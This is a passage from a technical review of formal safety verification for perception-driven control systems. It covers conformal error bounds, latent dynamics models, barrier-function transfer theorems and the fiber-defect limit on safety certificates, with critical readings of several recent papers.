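Scoring whole runs avoids the union bound. The engineer records 199 runs, takes the largest error in each, and uses the 190th smallest of these as the error bound. Every error in the next run is within this bound with a probability of at least 95%. Errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because each run contributes only one number.

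A single bound for all steps can still be loose, since it depends on the largest error in each run. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that gives each time step a weight and scores a run by its largest weighted error. Steps with typically large errors get small weights, so they no longer loosen the bound for the other steps. The weights have to come from runs not used for calibration, or the calibration scores and the new score would not be exchangeable.

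### What the 95% covers

If the verifier proves the low-dimensional loop safe for every error within the conformal bound, then the next run is safe with probability at least 95%. The true probability may be much higher, because an error beyond the bound does not necessarily cause a crash. But the guarantee applies to a run whose starting state and conditions are drawn at random in the same way as the calibration runs'. It does not apply separately to each starting state or kind of weather. The errors beyond the bound could all occur in low sun, in which case a car that drives east every morning could exceed the bound daily.

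A proof over all conditions would include those mornings, provided that its description of low sun is accurate. If a bound estimated from samples has a 5% miss rate, 50 of a fleet's 1,000 daily runs can break it. Reducing the miss rate to one in a million would take at least 999,999 calibration runs.

### Bounds that depend on the state

Perception errors often depend more on the state than on the time since the start of a run. Geng, Waite and colleagues give the example of a camera whose images blur at high speed. Their preliminary paper, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), therefore divides the state space into regions and computes a separate error bound for each.

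In the simplest version of this idea, a run's score for each region is its largest error there, or zero if the run never enters the region. A union bound then adds the risks over regions instead of time steps. With four regions and a total risk of 5%, each region may contribute 1.25%, which requires at least 79 runs. On the braking benchmark, the bound might be 3 m when the obstacle is more than 30 m away and 0.6 m when it is closer than 20 m. The verifier could still prove the car safe, because a large error at 40 m is harmless.

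The longer paper by Geng, Waite and colleagues uses a genetic algorithm to choose the regions and allows the risk to differ between them. When a reachable set overlaps two regions, the verifier splits it into two branches with different error bounds, and the number of branches can grow at every step. To keep the computation manageable, the verifier merges branches whose reachable sets overlap, which loosens the result. On an image-controlled mountain car and a 1:10 scale racing car with LiDAR, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with time-dependent bounds.

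In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng and colleagues use the same statistics to bound the difference between an entire image controller and its small stand-ins. With 60 runs per region and 95% confidence, the bound is the 58th smallest difference, so the sizes of the two largest don't affect it. Any change to the image controller requires new runs.

### Planning around the encoder's errors

A measured bound can also help a planner choose where to drive. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to reduce the features of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, to a few numbers that a linear function of the physical state should predict. Training penalises errors in that prediction and rewards numbers from which the planner could recover the full state over several steps.

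They then fit a polynomial b(s) to the remaining errors, keeping the curve low but penalising any calibration error above it. This isn't conformal prediction, and the fit may leave some errors above the curve. On 500 random test states, the curve covered 91.4% of the errors with 50 calibration points and 99% with 500. Using 1,500 points did not increase coverage further.

The planner uses system level synthesis, which chooses a trajectory together with the feedback that keeps the system near it. For each step, it works out how strongly an error at that step could affect every later state. In simplified form, and leaving out other disturbances, the plan must satisfy

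planned distance to obstacle ≥ sum over earlier steps of (effect of an error at that step) × b(state at that step).

Because b depends on the state, the planner can reduce the right-hand side by choosing a route where perception from the camera is accurate. In one test, a car with an overhead camera crossed a simulated parking lot whose middle was almost entirely hidden. The planner took the car around the hidden area, while a planner that ignored perception errors when choosing its route sent it through.

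The car violated a constraint in 1.6% of 750 simulated runs, compared with 6.5% for the planner that chose its route first and 55.9% for one that gathered information but left no safety margin. A simulated quadrotor with an onboard camera had no violations, and neither did a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in three runs in an office. Three runs without a failure are weak evidence, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

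Leeman and colleagues prove that the constraints hold if b is a valid bound at every step. With 99% coverage and independent errors, b would fail at least once in 26% of the car's 30-step runs. The constraints are violated much less often than that, which suggests that the margins usually prevent a violation when b fails, but the proof does not cover those cases.

### Conformal bounds in a latent world model

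VISION-SLS needs a model of the dynamics and images labelled with the true state. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) needs neither. Its encoder turns each image into a short code, which is extended with the change since the previous frame. A second network predicts the next extended code from the current one and the action. The method learns both networks from recorded images and actions, then calibrates the prediction error e, the actual next code minus the predicted one.

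An error of 0.1 may be normal in one coordinate of the code and unusually large in another. The method therefore estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which describes the typical size and direction of the errors, and scores each error e by eᵀΣ⁻¹e. The conformal bound on this score defines an ellipsoid of possible errors around each prediction. Allowing a miss rate of δ/T per step limits the total risk over a plan of T steps to δ, by a union bound. System level synthesis then computes a tube of codes around the plan. If the errors during a run are exchangeable with the calibration errors, and the disturbance model contains the error ellipsoids, the codes stay inside the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

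The planner also needs a way to identify unsafe codes. A classifier learns to do this from labelled images, and a separate conformal step adjusts its threshold so that it recognises a new unsafe image with a chosen probability. The theorem about the tube does not account for unsafe images that the classifier misses.

The table shows the percentage of simulated runs that satisfied the safety constraint, over about 35 random starts and goals per task. The version without tubes uses the same learned constraint but leaves no margin for errors. The safety filter overrides the planner when a learned function predicts danger.

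| Task and constraint | With tubes | Without tubes | Learned safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, forbidden range of angles | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moving a cube, gripper below 9 cm | 94.3 | 30.6 | 0 |
| Two arms carrying a rope over an obstacle | 100 | 69.4 | 37.1 |

The margins clearly help on the cube and rope, but the formal guarantee is weaker than these results. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the miss rate to 40%. Even if this is the total risk for a plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying in the tube for ten steps, or half a second, while a typical recorded rope episode has about 80 steps. They also tested the rope task with real robot arms, but they used the planner without tubes, so that experiment does not test the guarantee.

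The calibration set for the rope contains 80,000 transitions, but at 80 steps per episode that is only about 1,000 episodes' worth, and transitions from the same episode are not independent. The calibration data also come from the same expert runs as the training data. If the networks had trained on the calibration transitions themselves, their errors on them would probably be smaller than on new ones.

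### When the controller changes the data

Calibration data collected with one controller may not represent the states another controller reaches. Suppose a cautious driver collects the calibration runs and always starts braking 30 m from the obstacle. The data then contain no fast cars at 16 m, where the automatic controller makes its critical decision. The encoder's error there could be large without affecting the bound. The description of Stephen Tu's NSF project, *Latent Representation Learning for Verifiable Sensor Rich Systems*, calls such distribution shifts inevitable when learned components are used in feedback loops.

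The simplest remedy is to finalize the controller before collecting the calibration runs. If the proof then fails and the engineer changes the controller, the old runs no longer represent the new loop. Collecting new runs after every change restores the assumption but adds work. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* estimates which true states could have produced each reading, trains a controller that can handle all of them, and chooses further samples to improve both the estimate and the controller.

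Nath and colleagues' planner needs an error bound before it can run, so they calibrate the bound on runs by other controllers, with varied starts and goals. They also require the tube to stay inside an ellipsoid that contains 90% of the calibration codes. This keeps the planner away from codes unlike any in the data, but errors inside the ellipsoid may still be larger than they were in calibration. In their experiments without tubes, the ellipsoid did not consistently help. Adding it raised the share of safe runs from 25.0% to 30.6% on the cube but lowered it from 77.8% to 69.4% on the rope.

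### When the weather changes

A change in weather can invalidate a bound even if the car drives the same route with the same controller. Suppose 10% of the calibration runs took place in rain, and the bound fails in 2% of runs in dry weather and 32% of runs in rain. The overall failure rate is 5%, as intended. In a season when half the runs are in rain, it rises to 17%, and on any rainy day it is 32%.

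An engineer who knows the new share of rain can correct for it by reweighting the calibration runs. Each rainy run gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each dry run gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The engineer then raises the bound until the weighted miss rate is back to 5%. This assumes that new rainy runs resemble the earlier ones. The calibration data must also include rainy runs, because reweighting can't correct for a condition that is missing from the data.

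A shift-robust bound requires less knowledge. If the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between calibration and deployment, the miss rate in deployment is at most α + ρ. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% when ρ is 3%, the engineer calibrates for 2%, which means taking the 196th smallest of 199 scores instead of the 190th. If ρ is 5% or more, no finite bound can provide that guarantee with this method. In the rain example, ρ can be as large as 40% when rain goes from 10% to 50%, so the guaranteed miss rate is a useless 45%, although the true rate is 17%. The engineer also cannot learn from the old data how large ρ will be next winter.

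Recalibrating on site may be easier. Leeman and colleagues note that in a similar new environment an engineer only needs to refit b, without retraining the vision network, and their 50-point result suggests that a rough fit needs little data. The engineer still needs the true state for each new frame and has to notice that the environment has changed.

### Monitoring for unfamiliar images

A monitor watches for such changes while the system is running. It cannot check the perception contract directly, because this would require the true state. Miao and colleagues instead work backwards from a reading to the states that could have produced it, as described earlier. Mitra and colleagues describe a method for working out in advance which sequences of readings guarantee safety. The readings determine the commands, so if the starting state and the dynamics are known, they also determine where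 the vehicle goes.

Physical limits provide a simpler check. On the braking benchmark, the car moves at most 1.5 m towards the obstacle in one step and never moves away from it. If the distance reading rises by 5 m in one step, that reading or the previous one must be wrong. This check does not detect a constant overestimate of 2 m.

An out-of-distribution monitor scores each image directly for unfamiliarity, for example by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction can set the threshold so that a new image from the calibration conditions has at most a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm. At 20 frames per second, that still allows one false alarm every five seconds on average. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed alarms. A network may give a wrong output for an image with a low unfamiliarity score, and some failures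 are undetectable from the latent code alone.

An alarm is useful only if the system can still respond safely. A monitor could reduce false alarms by waiting for ten unfamiliar frames in a row, which takes about half a second. At 15 m/s, the car covers 7.5 m in that time and then needs 14.19 m to stop, so the images would have to become unfamiliar at least 21.7 m from the obstacle.

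## Latent dynamics and carrying guarantees back to the physical system

Most of the proofs so far use known dynamics f, but often an engineer has no usable f. For example, no simple formula describes a rope sliding over an obstacle. A drone with a hanging load has equations, but it also has 16 state variables, so a grid with ten divisions per variable would have 10^16 cells. In such cases an engineer can learn latent dynamics f_z, which predict the next code from the current code and the action, and prove safety for the codes. That proof covers only the learned model, so the engineer also needs a bound on how far the physical system can deviate from it.

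### Two ways to measure the difference

The conjugacy error introduced earlier measures this difference, and Lutkus and colleagues define two versions of it. Let x be the full state and κ a controller that reads only the code, so that u = κ(E(x)). A state and its code have different numbers of dimensions, so we can compare their movements only after converting states to codes or codes to states.

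The forward error compares codes:

‖E(f(x, u)) − f_z(E(x), u)‖ ≤ γ  for every x in a domain D.

In the first term, the real system takes a step and the encoder encodes the result. In the second, the encoder comes first and the latent dynamics take the step. The backward error compares states instead:

‖f(x, u) − E⁻¹(f_z(E(x), u))‖ ≤ γ  for every x in D.

Here E⁻¹ maps each code to one state, and encoding that state gives the code back. For continuous-time systems, both definitions compare rates of change.

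The theorems below need only one of the two errors to be small, but the backward error is harder to keep small. Suppose a car's state consists of its distance to an obstacle, its speed and its odometer reading, and the encoder drops the odometer. The forward error can be zero, because the odometer has no effect on the other two. The backward error is large, because E⁻¹ can assign only one odometer reading to each code, and that reading is wrong for almost every car. The forward error is therefore the natural choice for an encoder that discards information on purpose.

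### How far the barrier can fall

Suppose a designer has found a barrier function h on the codes, with

h(f_z(z, κ(z))) ≥ (1 − α) · h(z)  for every code z in the latent domain.

The number α, with 0 < α ≤ 1, is the largest fraction of its value that h can lose in one step. Where h is slightly negative, the condition still applies and forces h back towards zero.

In the physical system, the next code can differ from the predicted one by up to γ. If L is a Lipschitz bound for h, this changes h by at most Lγ, so

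h(next code) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current code) − Lγ.

If h is currently at least −Lγ/α, its next value is at least −(1 − α)Lγ/α − Lγ, which equals −Lγ/α. So h never falls below −Lγ/α.

With L = 1, γ = 0.05 and α = 0.5, this floor is −0.1. If h starts at 0, the guaranteed minimum is −0.05 after one step, −0.075 after two and −0.0875 after three, and it approaches −0.1 without passing it. The designer therefore needs a margin of 0.1, so every code of an unsafe state must have h < −0.1. The designer can get this margin by subtracting 0.1 from a function that is negative on every unsafe code, provided the result still satisfies the barrier condition.

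The barrier condition shrinks the old shortfall at every step while model error adds a new one, so the errors do not accumulate as they do in a reachable set. But γ must bound the error at every state in the region, so a single badly modelled state increases the margin everywhere.

In continuous time the floor is also −Lγ/α, but α is a rate and can exceed 1. A larger α gives a smaller margin but requires a controller that can push harder once h is negative. With the backward error, the theorem requires a Lipschitz bound for h(E(x)) as a function of the state, because that error is measured in the state's units.

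### Two cars and a cart-pole

Lutkus and colleagues tested the barrier theorem on a simulated system of two cars with six state variables in total. One car is controlled and can drive in any direction, while the other keeps a constant velocity. The code has three numbers, which represent the cars' relative position and the controlled car's heading. The latent dynamics receive the other car's heading separately, as a known constant.

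The model omits a disturbance of up to 1 unit of speed, which equals the uncontrolled car's speed. This disturbance is the only source of conjugacy error, so γ = 1. The barrier function is the distance between the cars minus 5, so L = 1. With α = 2, the floor is −0.5, so the cars always stay at least 4.5 apart, the required minimum. In the simulation, the disturbance constantly pushed the cars together, and the controlled car still reached its target without coming too close. The guarantee is proved for this model, but the example involves no learning, because Lutkus and colleagues wrote the encoder and the latent dynamics by hand.

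Their other example, a cart-pole, has a learned encoder. It uses a Lyapunov function V, for which the corresponding result is

V(next code) ≤ ρ · V(current code) + Lγ,  with ρ between 0 and 1.

Repeating this step brings V down towards Lγ/(1 − ρ) but not necessarily to zero. The theorem therefore guarantees that the system ends up in a region around the target, and the size of that region depends on the conjugacy error.

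The encoder reduces the cart-pole's four state variables to two. Lutkus and colleagues trained it on simulated 16-step runs that began close to upright, and found that training on predictions several steps ahead was critical for a low one-step error. They then designed a controller on the latent dynamics, fitted a Lyapunov function V, and estimated γ = 0.0183, L = 25.6 and ρ = 0.85. According to the theorem, a run that starts with V at most 6.71, the largest level inside the region they studied, ends with V at most about 3.13.

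The theorem multiplies the small conjugacy error by L/(1 − ρ), which is 171 here. With an error of 0.04, the final region would have been larger than the starting region, so the theorem would have guaranteed nothing. The bound is also loose. A direct calculation of the error's effect on V gave 1.93 instead of 3.13, and the simulated runs ended much closer to the target than either value implies.

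A low V does not necessarily mean that the pole is upright. The encoder has two outputs for four variables, so a surface of states has the same code as the upright position, and the system could in principle move along that surface without changing V. In the simulations it still moved to the upright position, but this does not follow from the theorem. Lutkus and colleagues checked the theorem's conditions only on a grid of points, over regions estimated from simulated runs. They present the result as an illustration of the theorem, not a rigorous verification of the cart-pole.

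Neither example uses images.

### Including the light in the state

The same theorem can cover a system with a camera, because it doesn't require the state x to be low-dimensional or measured. In this case, the full state is the pair (s, ξ), and the theorem's encoder is the camera followed by the image encoder, so the code of (s, ξ) is E(cam(s, ξ)). The forward condition is then the earlier requirement that f_z predict the code of the next image to within γ, for every s in D and all allowed ξ and ξ′.

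The discrete-time proof bounds one step at a time, so the nuisance ξ′ at the next step can take any value in the allowed range. The continuous-time version does not extend as easily, because it requires the code to change smoothly, and a sudden flash of light makes the code jump.

Invariance now means that the combined encoder is constant in ξ. The condition then no longer depends on either nuisance, and γ measures only how well f_z predicts the motion.

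If an encoder is not invariant, its effect on the guarantee depends on how the nuisance behaves. Suppose the code is d + b, where d is the true distance and b is an offset of 0 to 2 m that depends on the light. If the light can change between frames, the same next state can produce codes up to 2 m apart. The latent dynamics predict only one code, so γ is at least 1 m, and with L = 1 and α = 0.5 the required margin is 2 m. If the light stays constant during a run, γ can be zero, as in the earlier example of a constant offset, but the latent safe set must exclude every code up to 2 m. The proof fails for the braking car in both cases because its tolerance is only 1.06 m.

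The backward error suits images poorly because f_z would have to predict both the distance and the daylight at the next step, unless the designer leaves the nuisance out of the norm.

For a real camera, nobody can compute the largest error over all states and nuisances. An engineer can bound it for an image generator or estimate it from samples, as Nath and colleagues do with conformal ellipsoids for latent prediction errors. Lutkus and colleagues leave control from camera images and a probabilistic version of the conjugacy conditions to future work.

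### Barriers for an uncertain state

A controller rarely knows the state exactly, and a barrier function that is positive at the estimated state may be negative at the true one. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, therefore evaluate the barrier on a zonotope of possible states. Linear layers of the encoder turn a zonotope into another zonotope exactly. For the curved tanh layers, the method encloses the curve in a sloped strip. The result is a zonotope of codes with a centre c and vectors g₁, g₂ and so on, and it contains the code of every possible state. For a linear barrier function h(z) = w·z + b, the lowest value over this set is

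h(c) − ( |w·g₁| + |w·g₂| + … ).

At each step, the controller takes the action closest to its preferred one for which the barrier condition holds over the whole set.

The test system is a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a 0.8 m rod through a 1.2 m by 1.2 m gate. The encoder reduces the system's 16 state variables to eight. Three barrier functions cover vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the energy of the swinging load. Wu and colleagues allowed for estimation errors of 0.05 in positions and velocities and 0.02 in angles and their rates, and tried five starting situations. The quadrotor got through the gate safely in all five when the controller used the whole zonotope, in one when the controller used only the centre, and in two when the controller subtracted a fixed margin of 0.031 from the value at the centre.

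The fixed margin fails because the three barriers need different margins. On average, the lowest value over the zonotope was below the value at the centre by 0.070 for vertical clearance, 0.017 for sideways clearance and 0.006 for swing energy. If the vertical barrier is 0.05 at the centre, it may be −0.02 somewhere in the set, but subtracting the fixed margin still gives 0.019, so the controller does not detect the possible violation. For swing energy, the same margin is five times larger than necessary.

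In 135 of 3,324 evaluations, the barrier was positive at the centre but negative somewhere in the zonotope. Wu and colleagues call these false assurances of safety, but the zonotope is an over-approximation, so the negative value may not belong to any possible state. The test was also small, with only five hand-picked situations. The controller that used only the centre failed in the easiest one and succeeded in the next.

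The formal guarantee does not hold for this system, so the five safe passages are an experimental result. The controller reserves slack for errors in the latent dynamics, and for the guarantee to transfer, the slack for each barrier must be at least L times the conjugacy error. The largest conjugacy error in 547 validation steps near the gate was 2.46. Subtracting L times this error from the slack leaves −2.33 for vertical clearance, −1.48 for sideways clearance and −0.67 for swing energy, when all three must be at least zero. Judging by these figures, the conjugacy error would have to fall about tenfold, to 0.24. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and attribute it mainly to extreme swings near the edge of the training data, where their linear latent dynamics fit poorly.

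As printed, the formulas are also inconsistent about what the latent dynamics output. Training fits the output to the next code, but the barrier condition treats it as a rate of change. A proof would have to use one or the other throughout.

The experiment uses no images. With a camera, the encoder's input would be a set of possible images, so the method would also need one of the image generators from the earlier sections.

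### When one code has several futures

Latent dynamics that give one prediction per code leave everything they miss to γ. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, use a set of predictions instead. If f is the motion of the system together with its controller, the set of possible next codes is

g(z) = { E(f(x)) : E(x) = z }.

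In words, take every state with the code z, move each one forward a step, and encode the results.

In an example from the paper, a system has two variables, with next a = a + b and next b = 0.1a − b, and the encoder keeps only their sum, z = a + b. The next code is 1.1a, which z does not determine. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, z = 1 could come from a = 1 and b = 0, which gives a next code of 1.1, or from a = 0 and b = 1, which gives 0. So g(1) is the interval from 0 to 1.1, and any model that predicts a single next code has a conjugacy error of at least 0.55. For the distance-only code on the braking benchmark, g(d) is the interval from d − 1.5 to d.

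A ball of radius γ around a single prediction also contains every possible next code, but γ has to be large enough for the code with the largest prediction error. The set g(z) can be small wherever the encoder gives the same code only to states with similar futures, and it is a single point if those states always have the same next code.

### A convex encoder

To bound g(z) and identify which codes could belong to unsafe states, Reed and colleagues use an encoder whose outputs are convex functions of its inputs. They also require strictly increasing activation functions, a first layer and skip connections that are one-to-one, and full-rank weight matrices. These constraints are meant to prevent the encoder from folding its input. An ordinary ReLU network can do this, giving two distant groups of states the same code while the states between them get different codes. If the states that share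 a code form a connected set and f is continuous, then g(z) is also connected, and upper and lower bounds describe it well.

The constraints as stated do not quite guarantee this. Take the one-dimensional network

softplus(x) + softplus(−x) + 0.1x,  where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ).

The example encoder meets all the constraints, but it gives x = 0 and x ≈ −0.40 the same code, and no other input has that code. Reed and colleagues also suggest checking that the encoder's matrix of derivatives has full rank everywhere. This check would reject the example, whose slope is zero near x = −0.2, so the check seems necessary to the method. A disconnected g(z) would only make the bounds looser, but the next step also relies on the constraints.

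To find the unsafe codes, the method draws hundreds of thousands of samples from an unsafe region, encodes them and takes their convex hull. It then enlarges the hull by a distance that depends on the number of samples, so that with high confidence the hull contains the code of every state in the region. The calculation assumes that codes on the edge of the encoded region come from states on the edge of the original region. This fails in the softplus example, where the lowest code on the interval from −1 to 1 belongs to an interior point. The set of goal codes must be underestimated instead, so a code counts as part of the goal only if no state outside the goal can have it.

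### Bounding the set of next codes

Reed and colleagues learn g from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is larger where data are scarce. A Gaussian process predicts a single value, so they add a hidden variable c that selects one point from the set, so that next z = g̃(z, c). In the example above, c could be a, because the next code is 1.1a. A network learns to compute c from the full state during training, but in verification c may take any value in its range.

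For each coordinate of the code, the set g(z) then lies between

min over c of μ(z, c) − e  and  max over c of μ(z, c) + e,  where e = B · max over c of σ(z, c).

The constant B limits how irregular the true function can be. If B = 5 and σ never exceeds 0.01, then e = 0.05. With an accurate mean, the computed range for g(1) in the example would be −0.05 to 1.15.

A finite abstraction turns these bounds into a graph. The method divides the latent domain into cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another if the enlarged set of next codes from the first overlaps the second. Everything outside the domain becomes a single unsafe cell that no arrow leaves. A model checker, a program that exhaustively examines such graphs, finds any cells from which every path reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell. With a stated confidence, the system also reaches the goal safely from every state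 whose code lies in one of these cells.

In the experiments this confidence is at least 99.99%, but it covers only the sampling of regions. The rest of the proof assumes that the data are free of noise and contain the full state, that the engineer knows the set of states the system can reach in one step, and that the network that computes c has learned an adequate description. The true function must also belong to the family that the Gaussian process can represent, with a valid B. Reed and colleagues assume that the true function is within about 10⁻¹⁰ of a member of this family, since the family can approximate any continuous function. But such a close approximation may need a B so large that the bounds become useless.

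### A robot with 24 range readings

The largest test uses a simulated robot that steers around obstacles to a goal. Its state has 26 numbers, two for its position and 24 for LiDAR-like distance readings in evenly spaced directions. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls the robot using the readings and the direction of the goal. The encoder reduces the state to two numbers.

Reed and colleagues verified an average of 48% of the latent domain by volume over five trials. The encoder can stretch some areas and shrink others, so the verified share of starting positions may differ from 48%. Some of the unresolved cells near an obstacle contain both safe and unsafe starting states. Training the encoder took about eight minutes, and building the abstraction took about 100 minutes.

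The obstacles and the goal do not move, so the robot's position determines all 24 readings, and an encoder that reduced the 26 numbers to the position alone would lose nothing. Reed and colleagues expected two numbers to be enough, and the code they obtained looks like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. The experiment shows that the method can find a small system in redundant measurements, but not that it can reduce 26 independent variables to two.

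The smaller tests show why a reduction can help. For a system with three variables that spiral towards a target, the method verified essentially the whole two-dimensional latent domain. An abstraction learned from data in the original three dimensions failed because the slowest variable barely moved in one step, so staying in the same cell forever could not be ruled out. With an obstacle and three redundant variables added, the method verified 47% of the latent domain. About 60% of the simulated runs from cells it marked as failing still reached the goal safely. The enlarged unsafe region covered codes that belong to safe states, so marking a cell as failing does not falsify it in the sense used here.

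None of these tests used images, but the LiDAR readings jump when a beam moves past the edge of an obstacle, and pixel values also jump at such edges. Reed and colleagues fill in each jump with the values between its two ends. This keeps the bounds valid if their assumptions hold, but it leaves cells near the jumps unresolved.

### Discrete latent models with probabilities

An arrow in such a graph indicates only that a move is possible. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, learn a latent model with finitely many codes and a probability for every transition. They train a variational autoencoder on runs of a controller trained by reinforcement learning. This also produces a simplified copy of the controller, which chooses actions based on the codes. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can then compute, for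 example, the probability that the simplified controller reaches a goal before it enters a failure state.

Two losses link this model to the real environment. One is the average difference between the real and predicted rewards. The other is the average error in the transition probabilities:

L_P = average over visited states and actions of TV(real next code, predicted next code).

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same set of codes. Delgrange and colleagues use these losses to bound the bisimulation distance, introduced earlier as a training loss, between the environment and the latent model. They estimate the losses from samples, so the bounds hold with a chosen probability.

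The transition error accumulates over a run. If the real system and the latent model run side by side from a typical state, with their codes kept matching for as long as possible, they separate at each step with an average probability of L_P. Over T steps, the probability of any event therefore differs between the two by at most T · L_P. With L_P = 0.001 and the braking benchmark's 238 steps, this bound is about 24 percentage points.

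L_P is also an average, like the encoder scores, so it can be low even if the model is completely wrong in the rare moments just before a crash. The conjugacy error γ is a maximum, so it would include those moments, but it is much harder to establish.

Delgrange and colleagues assume that the system keeps returning to its typical states, as it does when training restarts it after every episode. They also require states with the same code to have the same labels, such as "unsafe", and describe a way to make this hold automatically. Such an encoder cannot give the same code to a safe state and an unsafe one, which avoids the most direct form of the problem that fiber defects measure.

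The bounds apply to discounted properties, which weight an event at step t by a discount factor raised to the power t. With a factor of 0.99, a collision certain to happen at step 238 counts as only 0.09. The discounted value approaches the true probability as the factor approaches 1.

Training these models takes many steps and careful tuning. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) replaces the variational autoencoder with one that compares distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It produced the simplified controllers up to ten times faster, with generally better latent models. Some simplified controllers outperformed the originals. In both papers, model checking covers only the simplified controller, so a guarantee does not extend to the original network.

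In the theory, the encoder receives the environment's state rather than a camera image. To apply the theory to images, an engineer would have to treat the state and the nuisance together as the environment's state, as above, and find a way to determine the safety labels from the image.

### Estimates from image sequences

*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) predicts from the first few image frames whether a robot will eventually succeed or fail. It extends MORALS, an earlier method that required the full state.

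A mask first turns every frame into a black-and-white silhouette of the robot, which removes lighting and texture. To capture speed, the encoder compresses a short sequence of these silhouettes into a code of two or three numbers. A network then learns to predict the next code. Training also uses the outcome of each run to pull the codes of successful runs together and push them away from the codes of failed runs.

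The method divides the latent space into cells and runs the learned dynamics for 12 steps from the corners of each cell. It draws a ball around each end point, with a radius based on how quickly nearby codes can move apart, and adds an arrow from the starting cell to every cell that a ball touches. Cells that can all reach one another form a group. A group that no arrow leaves is an attractor, where the system ends up. Its region of attraction consists of all cells with a path to it.

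Aladin and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. In the table, precision is the percentage of predicted successes that were real, and recall is the percentage of real successes that the method predicted.

| System | Precision, 2 numbers | Recall, 2 numbers | Precision, 3 numbers | Recall, 3 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 91 | 38 | 100 | 73 |
| Cart-pole, controller reads state | 29 | 30 | 100 | 68 |
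| Cart-pole, controller reads images | 73 | 14 | 99 | 73 |
| Acrobot | 100 | 49 | 97 | 70 |
| Pendulum | 41 | 88 | 100 | 47 |

A third number in the code makes the predictions much more reliable but also multiplies the number of cells. The original MORALS, which had access to the full state, reached 89% precision and 100% recall on the humanoid with a three-number code, so the image version misses more successes.

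For safety, precision matters more than recall, and 97% to 100% is a good result, but these figures are estimates from held-out runs. Aladin and colleagues describe regions of attraction as a formal guarantee of the long-term outcome, but they do not bound the conjugacy error, so such a guarantee could apply only to the learned dynamics. They also label an attractor by majority if both successful and failed runs end there. On Acrobot, 3% of the predicted successes were failures.

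The silhouettes also avoid most of the difficulty of separating state from nuisance. A simulator can easily produce a perfect mask, but on a street the mask would come from a vision network that can fail in low sun. Aladin and colleagues also trained the humanoid models on images with random noise, and the F-score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, fell from 0.54 to 0.26 with two numbers and from 0.84 to 0.30 with three.

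## When the encoder discards safety-relevant information

The forward conjugacy error γ compares only codes, so it does not measure anything the encoder discards. A discarded physical quantity can therefore drift until the system is unsafe while the latent dynamics predict every code perfectly.

### An exact latent model of an unsafe system

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian construct such a system in *Latent Safety Filters*. With convenient numbers, its two state variables change at these rates:

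rate of x₁ = u,  rate of x₂ = x₂,  true safety h = 1 − x₁ − x₂.

The system is safe as long as h is at least 0. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so the code is z = x₁. The latent model ż = u is exact, so γ = 0. A designer who sees only z might choose 1 − z as a barrier function, which would satisfy the barrier condition on the latent model.

Suppose the controller always outputs u = 0 and x₁ starts at 0. If x₂ also starts at 0, it stays there, and h stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it grows as 0.01·eᵗ, so h = 1 − x₂ reaches zero after about 4.6 seconds and about −3 after 6 seconds. In both runs, the code and the action stay at 0, and the barrier's value stays at 1. A monitor that reads only codes and actions receives the same input in the safe and unsafe runs, however much history it stores, so it must raise an alarm in both or in neither.

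This is consistent with the transfer theorem of Lutkus and colleagues. In this system, every value of x₁ can occur with an x₂ large enough to be unsafe, so their latent safe set is empty and the theorem provides no safety guarantee.

### Three conditions that rule out a certificate

A certificate, as Mootz and colleagues define it, is a function φ of the code that never overstates true safety:

φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x)  for every reachable state x.

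All states on a fiber have the same code, so φ(z) can be no higher than the lowest value of h among the reachable states on that fiber. The impossibility result states that there is a system with a bounded set of starting states for which no certificate exists. The direction that its encoder discards meets three conditions:

- It is unobservable, so the code never reveals it, even through its later motion.
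- It is unstable, so small differences in it grow.
- True safety is unbounded below along the reachable part of a fiber.

The third condition alone rules out a certificate, because values that fall without limit have no finite lower bound. The other two explain how a system that starts in a small region can reach such values, and why no monitor detects it.

If safety is bounded along the fiber, a certificate can exist even though the hidden variable is still invisible and still growing. Replace the safety function by

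h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5·tanh(x₂).

Since tanh never exceeds 1, x₂ can lower h by at most 0.5. The function φ(z) = 0.5 − z is then a certificate, and a controller that keeps z at or below 0.5 keeps the system safe for any value of x₂.

A time limit can have a similar effect. If x₂ starts no higher than 0.01 in the original system, it is below 0.55 after 4 seconds, so a proof for the first 4 seconds is possible. But this proof requires a model of x₂, which the latent dynamics do not include.

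### The fiber defect and the transfer bound

When safety varies only by a limited amount along each fiber, a designer can subtract that amount. Choose a reference state x_z on each reachable fiber. The fiber defect is

D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over all reachable states x with code z.

States safer than the reference do not add to the defect. Let D, written without an argument, be the largest defect over all reachable fibers, and let φ be the barrier function on the codes, which the previous section called h. The transfer bound requires φ to be calibrated, meaning that φ(z) ≤ h(x_z) at every reference state x_z.

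The proof is short. The earlier barrier theorem keeps φ at or above −Lγ/α. At any moment the system is in some state x with code z, and

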